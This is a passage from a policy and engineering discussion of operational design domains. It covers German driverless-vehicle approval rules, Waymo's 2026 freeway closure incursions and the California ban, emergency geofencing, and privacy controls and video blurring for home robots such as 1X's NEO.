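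This is a good way to stop a manufacturer from leaving out an awkward condition, which Hawkins considers one of the main dangers in writing an ODD. For any car that may hand control back, the list should also include the driver's attention, because the car's safety then depends on the driver too.

But declaring each condition separately can miss dangerous combinations. Suppose a car can detect a closed lane only from 200 metres away. At 100 km/h it gets there in 7.2 seconds, too soon for a distracted driver who needs 10 seconds to take over. The same driver would have 12 seconds at 60 km/h, or 18 seconds at 100 km/h if the closure were visible from 500 metres. An attentive driver might take over in time even in the original case. The car can cope with any two of high speed, poor visibility and a distracted driver, but not all three. If the manufacturer can only declare each condition "permitted"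 or "not permitted", it has to either forbid a condition that is often safe or permit the dangerous combination.

Under German law, a driverless vehicle with standing or unbelted passengers may not accelerate at more than 2.4 metres per second squared in regular operation. The limit can be higher in some cases, for example when everyone is wearing a seat belt.

If the limit also applies to braking, it matters which streets the vehicle uses. Not counting reaction time, a shuttle travelling at 50 km/h needs about 40 metres to stop if it brakes at 2.4 metres per second squared, and about 12 metres at 8 metres per second squared. If a child runs into the road 20 metres ahead, the shuttle can avoid her only by braking hard enough to throw its standing passengers over. The ordinance can be read as allowing the shuttle to exceed the limit to protect other people, but an operator would do better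 to avoid streets where this could happen, slow the shuttle down or make everyone sit.

### A safe car in an unsuitable area

The shuttle might pass both examinations without anyone noticing this problem. The KBA could find that it brakes gently with standing passengers and hard in an emergency, and the state authority could find that the street has good markings and a normal accident rate. The danger comes from combining standing passengers with a street where children often appear without warning. Somebody has to compare the shuttle's braking distances with the sightlines at each crossing to notice it.

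The vehicle permit requires a car to be able to reach a minimal risk condition, but whether there is a safe place to stop depends on the street. A car with a fault can pull over on a wide avenue, but it may block an ambulance if it stops on a narrow bridge. The ordinance requires the operator to remove a stopped car immediately if it endangers traffic, which helps only after the car has stopped.

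The number of cars matters too. Suppose a car drives 200 kilometres a day, stops unexpectedly once every 1,000 kilometres and blocks a lane for 15 minutes each time. One such car would block a lane once every five days. A hundred of them would do so 20 times a day, for a total of five hours, even though each car was as safe as before.

These stops may also happen at the same time. Under the act, a driverless car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition if its radio link to the technical supervisor fails. If the mobile network went down across a district, all 100 cars could stop within minutes. The KBA might test this with one car and find that it stops as it should.

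The law addresses part of the radio problem by requiring an operator who applies for an area to prove that the supervisor can switch off the car and approve manoeuvres there at all times. This is sensible because it ties the car's need for a connection to the actual coverage in that area. The requirement doesn't address what happens to traffic when the whole fleet loses that connection.

The state authority's third finding, on disruption and risk in the area, is broad enough to cover all these cases. The industry association Bitkom wants to delete this finding. Its *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) argues that the finding repeats the KBA's safety test, and that local authorities should check only whether the infrastructure is suitable. In the longer term, Bitkom would also move area approvals from the states to a central body such as the KBA.

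Some of Bitkom's complaints are reasonable, although its members would benefit from faster approvals. A local authority shouldn't repeat a brake test that the KBA has already done. It is also unclear whether adding a neighbouring street requires a completely new examination. Each car's registration document names the area approval, so a small extension can require new documents for the whole fleet.

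Even so, deleting the third finding would be a mistake. Without it, the remaining checks would compare the roads with the requirements listed in the vehicle permit. That works only if the KBA and the manufacturer have thought of everything the car might need, and a list written for one car is unlikely to include how many cars can safely stop in a particular street. Moving area approvals to the KBA could make evidence easier to share, but the KBA would still have to examine the car and the area together.

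How well an area suits a car can also change after approval. The state authority does not consider unforeseeable circumstances when it judges an area, but the car has to recognise roadworks and markings that are missing or damaged after a storm. If the roads temporarily stop meeting the car's requirements, the authority may suspend its approval of the area unless the operator shows that the car can still drive safely. Until the authority learns of the change, the car has to handle it on its own, as Waymo's cars have had to do at closed roads in California.

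A software update can also make a car less suited to its approved area. The KBA has to approve changes to the car, and the ordinance expressly requires it to inform the state authority when it revokes a vehicle permit. For smaller changes, the state authority seems to depend on the operator, who must report changes that affect the application. An update that makes the car brake earlier for uncertain objects, for example, might be an improvement on most roads but cause constant stops beside a hedge that moves in the wind. The KBA could solve much of this by sending every approved change to the authorities whose areas rely on that permit, with a note on which road conditions the change affects.

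## Waymo cars, closed roads and police orders in California

A German operating area changes only when an authority revises its approval. But police officers or a road crew can close part of an approved area within minutes, and a driverless car has to detect the closure while driving. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had repeated trouble with closures in 2026. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways.

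### Two halts in one year

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and halted them six months later, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. The suspension began on 19 May, and Waymo also recalled about 4,000 cars, the sixth recall for its fleet. In a post quoted by SFist (2026), a Bay Area passenger wrote that a car had "blasted through cones", swerved around trucks and sped away from the police. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reported that federal records listed 13 cases of Waymo cars entering closed freeway work zones, six in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area.

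Waymo began restoring freeway rides on 29 July, starting in Phoenix. Barmann (2026) writes in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* that Waymo had updated its software for construction zones and added "advanced scene recognition".

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

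A day later, another Waymo car encountered a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, highway patrol officers slow or hold traffic behind their cars, in this case while a crew cleared debris. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes the car edging towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitating. An officer swerved into the gap, and the car returned to the stopped lane. Barmann watched the video and thought the car "tried blasting past" the officers. Waymo says neither November incident involved an injury or a collision.

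The DMV's order took effect on 11 November, but the department didn't announce it until the 17th, in an email reported in Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The order applies to Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune).

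Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer declares its ODD and certifies that its cars can't drive themselves outside it. The DMV can then reduce that ODD, for instance by area, road type or weather. It could therefore remove freeways from Waymo's ODD even if neither the cars nor the roads had changed. By contrast, SAE International gives the example of a car that may not cross into Canada, and treats that legal limit as separate from the ODD.

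### Map, recognition or obedience

A car can end up in a closed lane for at least three reasons. The closure may be missing from its map, in which case the company would need better closure data. The car may fail to recognise the signs, cones or officers, which would require better perception. Or it may recognise them without treating them as an order, which would require a new driving rule.

The public record clearly supports only one of these explanations, for one group of incidents:

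| Incident | Missing from the map | Not recognised | Recognised but not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, up to May | possible | supported by Waymo's own filing | no evidence |
| Bay Area, May | possible | possible | possible |
| US 101, 5 November | possible | possible | possible |
| I-280, 6 November | unlikely to matter | possible | possible |

In a filing with the federal road safety agency, Waymo wrote that its Phoenix cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" into pre-planned construction zones. Because the closures were planned in advance, a map could have included them. So besides failing to recognize the signs, the cars either had a map without the closures or didn't use the information in it.

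The Bay Area passenger's account is harder to interpret. If the car swerved around trucks, it had detected them as obstacles, but a frightened passenger can't tell how its software classified the cones.

For US 101, the DMV has given the place and the number of cars but no technical explanation. If each car had an independent 1 per cent chance of missing the closure, all three would miss it one time in a million, so a shared cause is much more likely. The cars presumably had the same software and the same map, so the cause could be either a gap in the map or a flaw in the perception software. It would help to know how far apart the cars were, because a warning from the first might have stopped the others.

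A map was unlikely to help on I-280 because the officers set up the traffic break as they drove. The car evidently detected the patrol cars as objects, since it hesitated and didn't hit them, but it may not have identified them as police. Two slow cars with a gap beside them look like an ordinary chance to overtake, and Barmann wonders whether Waymo's cars recognise police only when their lights are flashing.

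Investigators could settle this with the car's logs, which should show how the software labelled the patrol cars and why the car moved. California requires a recorder that stores sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, but there was no collision here. The DMV can still ask the manufacturer for video, the software version and an account of what contributed to an incident. Extending the recording requirement to any case in which an officer has to block a car would be useful.

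The order contains no diagnosis of the fault, and the rules didn't require one. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an imminent hazard as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete. The DMV based its finding on "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment. Its spokesman told KQED that the traffic break had also contributed (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

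### An empty lane without permission

The pavement in a closed lane may be in perfect condition. On I-280, the lanes beyond the patrol cars were probably emptier than usual, so a car that checked only the surface, visibility and traffic would have assessed them as unusually good for driving. The only physical problem was some debris further on, which the car may have been too far away to detect.

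The officers knew about the debris, so their order gave the car information that its sensors lacked. This is one reason why a car should obey police even when it can't detect any danger. Road workers depend more directly on cars obeying, because they may turn their backs to a lane they believe is closed.

California's rules cover some of this. A manufacturer must certify that its cars are designed to comply with traffic law, except when breaking it is necessary for safety. It must also keep its maps up to date with changes to "the physical environment and physical infrastructure", and consider reliable public information when appropriate. The map requirement suits a new junction better than a closure, because officials may decide to close a road before anything on it physically changes. The DMV could fix this by also requiring map updates when permission to use a road changes.

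### Emergency geofencing

Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 California law, also lets officials alert driverless cars to a closure by sending the manufacturer an "emergency geofencing message" that directs its cars to leave or avoid an area. The law took effect on 1 July 2026, four months before the incidents on US 101 and I-280.

Dispatchers, police officers and first responders can all send such a message. They identify the area by an address, an intersection, coordinates or any other customary description, and say how long the restriction will initially last, though they can extend it later. The manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of receiving the message.

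The manufacturer must issue its instruction within two minutes, but the last car has no deadline to leave. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) states that any car inside "must exit" and no more may enter, but the regulations themselves are weaker. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters objected that a draft went beyond the law, and the department rewrote its definition of an avoidance area around the duty to issue directions. A company could therefore meet its deadline even if its cars took another ten minutes to leave, although the DMV may restrict or suspend its permit if cars violate the zone.

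Geofencing probably would not have prevented either November incident. The law defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence", which excludes planned roadworks like those in Phoenix and probably the closure on US 101. Debris on I-280 could well qualify, and highway patrol officers are among the officials who may send messages, but the patrol said it hadn't been in contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

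Traffic breaks also move. If officers lead the traffic at 50 km/h, the front of the queue travels about 1.7 kilometres in two minutes, so a fixed area would soon be in the wrong place. An official who wants to use the system must first notify the manufacturer, which then has 30 business days to provide the necessary details. This process is reasonable for a dispatch centre that will send many messages, but it doesn't help an officer who has never used the system and finds debris in the fast lane.

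### Permissions delivered by map

A map works better for planned closures. The NDS Association's *NDS.Live Specification* (2026) describes a map format in which a server marks each road or lane as ALLOWED or PROHIBITED for a given driving system. The server can use information the car lacks, such as reports from other cars or road operators.

The driving system must never be activated in a prohibited lane, but even in an allowed lane the car still has to check the conditions with its own sensors. Mistakenly prohibiting a lane prevents some trips, whereas mistakenly allowing a closed one means the car must rely on its own sensors to recognise the closure.

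A clearance can also depend on the time. For a work zone that operates from 22:00 to 05:00, the server could prohibit the lane during those hours and allow it otherwise, without issuing a new map each evening. But if the crew finishes late, the server would allow the lane at 05:00 while workers are still in it. A safer design would keep the lane prohibited until the crew confirms it has left.

NDS.Live standardises how the decision reaches the car but not how anyone makes it. If the crew does not report a closure, the lane stays allowed, much as an unlisted drone zone looks like open airspace. The NDS Association describes the clearance mainly as a condition for switching automation on. A car already driving when its lane becomes prohibited needs a further rule, like the one in VDA's release zones, which specifies whether a robot should stop, continue or leave.

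### From the closure to the last car out

Suppose a building catches fire at noon and firefighters close the surrounding streets. One Waymo car enters the area every 45 seconds, and none of them recognises the cordon. Apart from the two-minute limit, the figures are invented:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | firefighters close the streets |
| 12:03:00 | a dispatcher sends the geofencing message |
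| 12:05:00 | Waymo directs its fleet, at the last permitted moment |
| 12:05:15 | the cars receive the direction, just after one more has entered |
| 12:07:15 | the last car leaves, after driving 600 metres at 18 km/h |

Seven cars enter after the closure, and the last leaves more than seven minutes after the street closes, even though Waymo has met its deadline. If the dispatcher sent the message after 30 seconds instead of three minutes, the last car could leave at 12:04:45. If Waymo also took 10 seconds instead of two minutes, it could leave at 12:02:55. Both changes seem achievable, because the dispatcher could send the message with the same command that closes the street, and Waymo could forward it automatically.

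A car travelling at 65 mph on a freeway covers about 3.5 kilometres in two minutes, so it could drive through an entire work zone before the company had to do anything. Geofencing can keep later cars away, but the first to arrive still have to recognise cones and officers by themselves.

### When stopping blocks the road

A fire engine may block the last car in this example from leaving. California and SAE International both define the minimal risk condition as a stop, so a car outside its ODD might stay where it is. But the geofencing message requires the car to leave, and a stopped car could block the next fire engine.

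The DMV's rules don't settle this conflict in advance. Manufacturers must describe how their cars react outside their ODD, and the listed options include stopping, moving out of the traffic lanes, and continuing to a safe place. Officials at the scene must be able to reach a remote operator within 30 seconds, and the operator can immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

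Speed matters a great deal when a car drives out of a closure. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 91 metres to stop from 100 km/h, but only about 2 metres from 10 km/h. At 10 km/h, it would take three minutes to leave a closure 500 metres long. Firefighters would probably prefer this slow exit to a car parked across their route, and road workers would certainly prefer it to a car accelerating to freeway speed among their trucks, as the passenger described in May.

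There is still a good argument for stopping, because a car that has just misread a closure may also misread the way out and drive over a fire hose or towards people on foot. I think the car should by default leave slowly if it has a clear path with nobody nearby, and otherwise pull as far aside as it can and call the remote operator. An instruction from an official at the scene should override both, since that person can see what is needed there.

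As with the care-home robot, the right response depends on whether the car has lost the ability to drive there or only the permission. If the software classes both cases simply as "outside the ODD", it can't determine whether the car should stop or leave.

### Waymo's injury-crash comparison

In September 2026, Waymo published its own safety comparison, covering more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, an 82 per cent reduction, as quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That works out to roughly 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

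Independent evidence also favours Waymo. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

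These figures don't measure how often the cars obey a closure. A car that drives through a work zone and hits nobody adds nothing to the injury count. Even if each of the 13 incursions in the federal records had injured someone, the total would have risen only from about 185 to 198, and Waymo's reduction would have fallen only from 82 to about 81 per cent. The data also end in June, before the July software update and the November incidents.

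Driverless cars that don't follow police orders make extra work for police even when there is no crash. On I-280, officers protecting a debris clearance had to use their cars to block a robotaxi. If police can't rely on driverless cars to stay behind them, they may need more officers for each closure.

In Waymo's defence, human drivers also enter closed lanes, and the injury figures don't show whether they do so more or less often per mile than Waymo's cars. If passengers switch to human drivers for freeway trips, the ban could increase injuries. The DMV could have chosen a narrower restriction, such as shorter operating hours or a person in each car. But its earlier restrictions and Waymo's software changes hadn't stopped the incursions, and traffic breaks can happen at any hour, so a temporary ban limited to freeways seems proportionate to me.

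Before the cars return, the DMV wants sufficient evidence that they can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Counting how many closures the cars encounter and obey would be more useful than another crash comparison. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars breach fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 varied encounters without a breach. The order covers its driverless-testing permit, so Waymo would presumably have to collect these encounters in simulation, on closed courses, outside California, or with a person in the driver's seat.

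## Privacy conditions for robots in private homes

Residents set most of the rules for a robot in their home, whereas public authorities set most of the rules for a driverless car. Many of the residents' rules concern who sees what the robot's cameras record. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, point out that a robot's mobility and many sensors let it collect data that a fixed camera or microphone can't. A family can aim a security camera at the front door, but a robot that tidies up has to look into most of the rooms.

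An ODD could easily include the condition "no cameras in the bedroom", much like the care-home robot's bathroom rule. It is less clear whether this covers what residents mean by privacy. The difficulty is most obvious with a robot that sends images to people outside the home.

### The controls on 1X's NEO

NEO is a humanoid robot for household chores from the Norwegian-American company 1X, announced in October 2025 in *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025). It is 5 feet 6 inches tall, weighs 66 pounds and costs $20,000, or $499 a month. If NEO hasn't learned a chore, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X "Expert" guides it remotely.

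The company and the press describe the Experts' share of the work differently. 1X's product page, *NEO Home Robot*, describes NEO as autonomous by default. But according to The Jerusalem Post, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, admitted that remote operators would do most of the work at first. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected the first robots to reach American homes at the end of 2026 and operators to control them initially. In late October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры* (2026) still described NEO as working under an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

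1X has told journalists about four privacy controls:

| Control | Who sets it |
|---|---|
| Time windows in which operators may take over | the owner, in an app |
| Approval before an operator takes control | the owner |
| No-go zones | the owner |
| Blurring of people in the video | 1X, for people who don't want to appear |

Reports differ on two of these conditions. The Robot Report describes the no-go zones as places the robot will never enter, whereas Ynetnews' *NEO* describes them as places it may not enter under remote control. If the second description is correct, NEO could still enter a bedroom by itself with its cameras on. Both outlets report that faces are blurred, but The Jerusalem Post reports that figures are blurred, which would hide much more.

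1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which 1X updated the day before the launch, includes none of the four controls. It covers website visitors, orders, cookies and job applicants, but not robot cameras, video from homes or remote operators. The launch announcement doesn't mention the controls either. A buyer would need another document to find out how long 1X keeps video from their home and who may watch it.

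A privacy control can also block a chore. 1X gives laundry as an example of a task for an Expert. If the laundry basket is in a bedroom that the owner has marked as a no-go zone, the Expert can't reach it. According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, Børnich describes privacy as a sliding scale and says NEO works better the more data its owner gives up. He is honest about this tradeoff, but it gives owners a reason to relax their settings a little each time a chore fails. The robot should at least report that a privacy setting blocked the chore, so that the owner can move the basket instead of removing the no-go zone.

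Ending a session can also cause problems. If the owner withdraws permission while an operator is using NEO to carry a glass of water, NEO has to be able to put the glass down without the operator.

These are 1X's promises, which are weak evidence of how well the controls work. An independent tester could start with the no-go zones by asking both the robot and an operator to enter them from different directions, then repeating the test after someone has moved the furniture. The tester should also check what the cameras record through an open door. NEO has two 8.85-megapixel fisheye cameras. If each spreads about 3,000 pixels across 180 degrees, a face 15 centimetres wide would take up about 36 pixels from 4 metres away. NEO could therefore stay in the hall, outside the no-go zone, and still send a recognisable picture of someone in bed, just as a drone can film a clinic's garden from outside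 the clinic's privacy zone.

### The Roomba test images

An earlier home robot shows how images can go astray after a robot has done exactly what its testers allowed. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review revealed that intimate pictures from test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaners had ended up on social media. The follow-up, MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), traces their route:

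1. The vacuum cleaners recorded images in the homes of testers and employees.
2. iRobot passed images to data-labelling companies, including Scale AI in San Francisco.
3. In a 2020 project, gig workers in Venezuela labelled the objects in them, to help train iRobot's recognition software.
4. Some workers shared at least 15 images in social media groups where they talked about their work. One showed a woman on the toilet and another showed a minor.

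iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI after the magazine asked about the images. Its chief executive, Colin Angle, stressed that they came from paid data collectors and employees who had signed consent agreements, not from customers.

Testers then gave the magazine copies of the agreements they had signed. The main agreement allowed iRobot to use video and images for machine learning, but never explicitly mentioned that people would look at them. iRobot replied that tests involving labelling had further, specific terms. One tester, Igor, who works in IT, had understood that people would label his videos and didn't mind, but he objected to the storage and controls that let a contractor export them.

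A check of the room, the time and the camera would have found nothing wrong in these homes, because the testers had let the vacuum cleaners in and knew the devices were recording. A security test of the device could also miss the problem, because a device can transmit a picture securely to a company that later shares it carelessly. Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas* quotes a review of another model, the Roomba i3, that found "no issues of any kind", and then discusses the leaked images.

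### The same bedroom with a different recipient

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains what went wrong better than a distinction between private and public rooms does. Under this theory, a flow of information respects privacy if its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and terms of transfer fit the norms of its setting. For example, a patient may tell a doctor about an illness in confidence, but the doctor may not tell the patient's employer.

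Suppose Marta is in bed at 21:00, recovering from an operation, and can't find her glasses. She asks her robot to photograph the bedside table. The picture also shows Marta and her medicines. The room, the hour, the camera and the picture are the same in each of these cases:

| Recipient | Terms | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marta, on her phone | the robot uses the picture to find the glasses, then everyone deletes it | acceptable |
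| A contractor of the manufacturer | the same | not acceptable, since Marta expected nobody else to see it |
| A contractor of the manufacturer | the same, and Marta approved the contractor beforehand | acceptable |

A map that marks rooms as private has to treat all three cases alike. If it marks the bedroom as private, Marta can't get help from her own robot, but if it doesn't, the contractor may see her in bed without her agreement. Adding hours to the map wouldn't help, because all three cases happen at 21:00.

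Room and recipient also fail the swap test. Marta may be happy to see pictures of her bedroom and to let a contractor see pictures of the kitchen, but if the recipients were swapped, the contractor would see her bedroom, which she may not want.

There is some evidence that people think about home robots in this way. *Is it always watching?* (2025) reports interviews with 19 American users of smart-home devices and chatbots, whose concerns and expectations varied widely with the use of the robot. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) recommends privacy policies that depend on context, because an image that is harmless in a warehouse may be very sensitive in a home or a hospital room.

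The theory is harder to apply where no norms exist yet, and few families have customs about remote robot operators. The nearest comparison may be a cleaner, whom many people allow into their bedroom. But a cleaner normally doesn't record the room or use the recording to train a robot to do the job. A household would have to decide which of these differences matter, and its members may disagree.

### A limit on what the robot may send

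Engineers can still write the recipient into a rule that a robot can check. The robot can detect which account or session receives its video much more reliably than whether a person minds. Amazon makes a similar distinction for its home robot Astro, which processes sensor data for indoor navigation on board and sends video to the cloud only for features such as live view, video calls and recorded patrols. A light on Astro's periscope shows when it is streaming, so guests can tell without the owner's app.

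This rule works better as a limit on the robot's actions than as a condition in its ODD. A robot that loses permission to send video from the bedroom can then stop sending it and keep folding clothes. If the ODD required that permission, losing it would count as an ODD exit, and the robot might stop moving beside Marta's bed with its cameras still running.

The robot can check only the first recipient of a recording. It cannot detect whether an operator takes a screenshot or the company passes the recording to a contractor. *From bits to atoms* lists measures that apply later, including access logs, limits on how long companies keep data, and the removal of faces and identities. An assessor would have to inspect the company's offices and contracts to check these measures, so testing the robot alone could not establish that it meets the whole privacy norm.

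### Hiding people without hitting them

Blurring is meant to let a remote person help without seeing who lives in the home. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception*, built a filter that applies a written rule to live video, such as "if there is a person, never show a face". It processes each frame in four steps:

1. A detection model looks for every type of object named in the rule.
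2. The filter converts the model's confidence into a lower bound on the probability that the detection is correct, using labelled example images.
3. It multiplies the bound for the earlier frames by the bound for this one.
4. If the result is below a threshold chosen by the user, the filter blurs more objects and calculates again. Otherwise it releases the frame.

In a demonstration in a private home, the rule was to hide all people, laptops and medicines in the video, and the probability of following it had to be at least 0.80. The final lower bound on that probability for the whole run was 0.81, which leaves up to a 19 per cent chance that the video broke the rule somewhere.

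Longer videos make the bound harder to maintain, because each new frame multiplies it by a number no greater than 1. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, one uncertain frame reduces it from 0.8 to 0.56 (0.8 × 0.7). The filter can process about 14 frames a second on a graphics processor when the rule names one type of object. An hour of video at that rate has 50,400 frames, so keeping the bound above 0.80 would require an average failure probability per frame below about 4.4 in a million.

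The calculation also assumes that the labelled examples resemble the home. Like a machine-learning component in an aircraft, the filter therefore has its own ODD, and a dim bedroom might be outside it.

The measured results are better than the bound suggests. On artificial videos of 10 to 200 images, the filter concealed 97 per cent of the private objects on average. However, these videos mixed pictures of people with random images, so they are an easier test than an hour of footage of someone walking in and out of a kitchen.

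A privacy filter that hides people can remove information the robot needs to avoid them. Choi and colleagues tested this with a small ground robot, which stopped for people and cars in the same way with and without the filter. That encouraging result may not carry over to the home, where the rule hid the whole person, because the ground robot's rules covered things such as faces and number plates and could leave a person's body visible. In a separate test, detection of other objects got worse once the rule named five or more types of private object, because the blurred areas started to cover those other objects too.

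The filter also takes about 69 milliseconds per frame for each type of object, so a rule about people, laptops and medicines would take about 0.2 seconds. At its top walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, NEO would cover 29 centimetres in that time. If its safety software waited for the blurred image, the robot would need that much more room to stop.

A better design would give the sharp images to the collision-avoidance software on the robot and send only blurred video out of the house. The robot could still detect a child on the floor, but its software would have to be able to override the operator, who might mistake the blurred child for a pile of clothes.

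Switching off the cameras would be riskier. The care-home robot still had lidar in the bathroom, but the only sensors 1X lists for NEO are cameras, microphones and motion sensors. Without its cameras, NEO would probably have to stay out of the room or stand still.

### Less detail at close range

A robot can also record less detail in the first place. *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports two online surveys on how much detail people would accept.

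In the first survey, of 62 people, 66 per cent would not let a robot clearly scan everything in their private spaces, and 78 per cent were uncomfortable with it capturing clear images of private information. Respondents preferred a camera that records a low-resolution image to one that takes a sharp image and blurs it afterwards. This is sensible, because the low-resolution camera leaves no sharp original for a contractor to leak. Most considered 32 × 32 pixels or fewer acceptable for a face or an identity card, and preferred 16 × 16 or fewer.

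The second survey showed 149 people still images from ten journeys by a real robot towards a face, a passport, a credit card or a private chat. Each image came in four resolutions, from 384 × 384 pixels down to 8 × 8. Participants chose the highest resolution at which they thought the image contained no private information, and the highest at which the information was there but not recognisable:

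| Distance from the private content | Odds of a stricter choice: no private information | Odds of a stricter choice: not recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 m | 1 (baseline) | 1 (baseline) |
| 0.9 to 1.2 m | 3.6 times | 1.1 times, no clear difference |
| 0.3 to 0.45 m | 7.6 times | 10.1 times |

This is largely because a face fills more of the image when the robot is closer. With a 60-degree lens and an image 32 pixels wide, a face 15 centimetres wide spans about 1.4 pixels at 3 metres and about 10 at 40 centimetres. Huang and colleagues therefore propose a rule that lowers the resolution as the robot gets closer and can be made stricter or looser for each user.

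The rule removes the most detail when the robot is close enough to touch someone or pick something up, which is when it needs to see clearly. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that low resolution can also make navigation worse. To apply the rule, the robot has to detect that it is approaching a sensitive object such as a passport, which it may not recognise at 16 × 16 pixels. It could instead measure its distance to the nearest object of any kind, but it would then blur its view of many harmless objects, such as tables.

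Neither question about the journeys specified who would receive the image, so the answers don't show whether people would accept more detail on their own phone than on a contractor's screen. Most participants were young adults, and they judged still pictures rather than a robot moving around their own home. A survey of older people who live with a robot could give quite different numbers.

### Personal data for privacy settings

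Enforcing a more precise privacy rule often requires more information about people. According to Ynetnews, 1X promises to blur the face of anyone who doesn't want to appear. To do this automatically, NEO would have to recognise either the people who have agreed to appear or those who have refused, and might need to store a template of each face. A guest would then have to give the robot biometric data to keep their face out of its video. Blurring everyone's face avoids this problem, but an operator who can't tell two residents apart might give one of them the other's medicine.

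Consent poses a similar difficulty. NEO's owner sets the time windows, but the owner's children, lodger and visitors also appear in the pictures. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project made this point about the Roomba agreements, which left one tester to consent for the whole home. To check that everyone present had agreed, the robot would have to find out who was there.

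Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human-Robot Interaction in Embodied Intelligence Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls* that fixed controls can't protect people from robots that draw conclusions from what they see. A robot that never enters the bathroom may still infer an illness from the pill boxes in the kitchen. Their position paper uses contextual integrity to propose robots that learn each person's privacy norms through interaction.

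They are right that a zone can't prevent such inferences. But a robot that learns what embarrasses Marta has to keep a record of it, and that record is itself sensitive. The robot also has to make mistakes before it learns, some in front of a remote operator. And if its rules change every week, last month's approval is little evidence of how it behaves today.

There is still fairly little research on these problems. *Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 96 papers and found that earlier surveys had focused more on security attacks and defences than on privacy.

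### Why simple zones are still useful

A no-go zone doesn't account for who receives information or why, but it has practical advantages over subtler rules. A resident can state it simply, as in "not in the bathroom", and can see when the robot breaks it. The robot needs to know its own position but not who is at home.

An auditor can test a ban on entering a room without first deciding what the family considers appropriate. For example, the auditor could send the robot on 300 varied errands that would be quicker through the forbidden room. If the robot never enters, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that it would enter on fewer than 1 per cent of similar errands. The auditor could also test whether the robot looks in by keeping the door open and checking the recordings.

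Families can help set a robot's boundaries. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) describes a study in which each family agreed with the researchers where a prototype could move, was told when it would take pictures and had privacy switches. Some participants still found the robot intrusive, so zones and switches don't remove all the discomfort of living with a mobile camera.

The best argument for a zone is that it also protects against recipients nobody anticipated. If the test Roomba had not entered the bathroom or taken pictures through its door, there would have been no picture for iRobot to send, for Scale AI to pass on or for a worker in Venezuela to share. A rule about recipients would have had to hold at each of those steps.

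If a robot is kept out of the bathroom, somebody else has to clean the floor, and the robot can't help a resident who falls there. Many households could reasonably accept this for one or two rooms and, in the other rooms, limit what the robot sends out of the house. Marta's robot, for example, could stay out of the bathroom but enter her bedroom as long as no video leaves the house without her approval.

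## Operating limits based on ranked values in traffic

Traffic rules often leave a car with several safe and legal options that differ in fuel use, travel time and consideration for other people. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Value-Aligned Operational Design Domain (VODD), an ODD that includes the priorities for choosing among such options.

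A value conflict arises when every available option compromises some relevant value, whether moral, legal, social or safety-related. Most such conflicts are ordinary. When one lorry overtakes another on a motorway, the slower driver can ease off so that the overtaking finishes sooner. This helps the traffic behind but delays the driver's own delivery, and no regulation requires it.

### From the moral ODD to the VODD

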